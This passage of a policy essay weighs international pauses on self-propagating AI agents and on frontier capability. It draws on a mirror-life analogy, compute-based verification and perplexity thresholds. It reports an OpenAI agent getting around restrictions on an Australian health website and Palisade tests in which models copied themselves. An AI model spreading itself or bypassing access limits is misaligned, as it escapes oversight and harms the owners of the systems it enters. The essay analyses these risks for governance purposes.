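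None of this commits either country to a pause. Without a published text, nobody can say what would violate the guardrails, so neither side can accuse the other of a violation. The incident channel may be more useful at first. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government health website, and that the authorities there did not hear about it until September. If an American company takes three months to tell an ally, a warning to China about an agent spreading there could easily come too late.

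The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A rule on human oversight could include a ban on agents that spread without approval, but so far the compact is only a proposal.

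Governments may also be less willing than companies to renounce self-propagating agents, because some have already used self-copying programs as weapons. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere. In 2017 NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. An AI agent that could choose its own targets might appeal to the same governments.

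### Renouncing something even if rivals do not

In RAND's strategy for mirror life, Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work with other scientific powers, starting with China, to assess the risks and set norms before anyone can make a mirror organism. They warn that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Secrecy would not work either, because the materials and skills exist in many countries. Some of this cooperation has begun through the Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is preparing recommendations for governments. One of its four co-chairs leads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

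Kalra and colleagues also say that the United States should promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. An example with invented numbers shows why this could make sense. Suppose a release of mirror bacteria would do 100 units of harm to every country, each programme to make them has an independent 50% chance of ending in a release, and whoever makes them gains 1 unit.

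If its rival refrains, a country loses nothing by also refraining, but loses 49 on average by going ahead (half of 100, minus the gain of 1). If the rival goes ahead, the country loses 50 on average by refraining and 74 by joining in, which raises the chance of a release to 75% (75, minus the same gain). The country does better by refraining whatever its rival does, because a second mirror bacterium adds danger and gives no protection against the first.

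The argument depends on the gain being small. With the same risks, a country that could gain 30 would do whatever its rival did. If it could gain more than 50, it would go ahead regardless.

**General AI abilities** fit the mirror-life argument poorly, because their gains are large and immediate. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so a country that fell behind would also lose protection. Each country would therefore want good evidence that the other was keeping to the pause. If a country's leaders thought the gains outweighed the danger they would add, no such evidence would persuade them to stop.

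Agents meant to spread are closer to mirror life. A country can protect its computers from someone else's agent by fixing their security weaknesses, but having its own agent doesn't protect them. A country with more computers than its rivals also has more to lose if its own agent gets out of control. But an intelligence agency might value the ability to sabotage a chosen target, and a spreading agent would probably be easier to stop than mirror bacteria. A country could sensibly renounce such agents without waiting for its rivals, although its intelligence agencies would probably object.

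RAND's advice about engaging early is harder to apply to AI. Companies in the United States and China already sell advanced models, and American policy treats China as an opponent. The licence rule that limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen talks. The rule could give the United States something to offer in a later agreement, but it gives China a reason to suspect that a joint pause is meant to keep it behind.

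### Checking that rivals comply

Even countries that want to pause need a way to check on each other. AI Impacts points out that people would soon notice a nuclear power plant being built, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine.

The largest training runs need a great deal of equipment. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, would keep about 32,000 modern processors busy for three months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. Other countries could find a site that size from its power supply and chip purchases, but they would need inspectors inside or trustworthy records from the machines to learn what the site was running.

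Ordinary companies have little reason to break a pause on self-propagating agents, but nobody could verify it from outside, because someone could develop such an agent from an existing model on one processor, which uses about as much power as a toaster. The alternative is a pause on general AI abilities, which other countries could partly verify but companies have strong reasons to break.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki wants companies to compare how capable their models are using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on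 how far AI surpasses people. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further.

A shared number would make promises easier to compare, and companies could calculate it without revealing how their models work. But they would all have to use the same text, and an independent party would have to keep it secret so that no company could train its model on it. OpenAI has not set the first limit or said what evidence would allow a company to go past it.

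Perplexity would also be a poor guide to whether a model can spread. In Palisade's tests, a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself more often than one with 122 billion, and both are far smaller than the models OpenAI has in mind. A pause on self-propagating agents would need a separate test, like those AISI and Palisade have run.

Opponents of long bans on AI worry that enforcing them would eventually require a global police state, because research could move to countries with weaker rules and better methods could make powerful AI possible on a personal computer. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that governments have restricted other technologies without one. This reply is persuasive for the largest training runs, which need equipment that few companies can make, but less so for self-propagating agents, because small models that can copy themselves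 already run on a single processor.

### Criminals and users of open weights

Some people would ignore any pause. Air and colleagues note that self-copying malware is already a routine threat and that criminals could use AI agents to make it more adaptable. People who already break the law to steal passwords or extort money will not be deterred by a promise between AI companies.

Persuading most of these people would not be enough either, because a single release could still keep spreading if its reproduction number (R) were above 1. AI Impacts warns that rules as effective as those on nuclear power would be inadequate if one AI system could endanger everyone.

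A pause by developers could still affect what criminals can do, because most of them use models and tools made by others. Developers could agree to test models for self-replication before releasing their weights, or to withhold software designed to help agents spread. This would follow the same reasoning as the proposed firebreak around mirror life.

A pause would have to include the developers of open-weight models, but current proposals mostly leave them out. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) presents OpenAI's position, which calls for national and international standards for when AI development should slow or stop. These standards would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. Lehane opposes turning the standards into a policy on open weights, even though he expects open models to approach the abilities of today's best models.

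A pause among closed developers may cause only a short delay, because open models could catch up. In Palisade's tests, the open Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, though the comparison is rough because the two models used different harnesses and GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model. Claude Opus 4.6 was well ahead of both. If an open model catches up with it, criminals will be able to use that model whether or not Anthropic and OpenAI have paused. There are still good reasons to protect open models, which let hospitals and governments run AI on their own machines and keep a few companies from controlling the technology.
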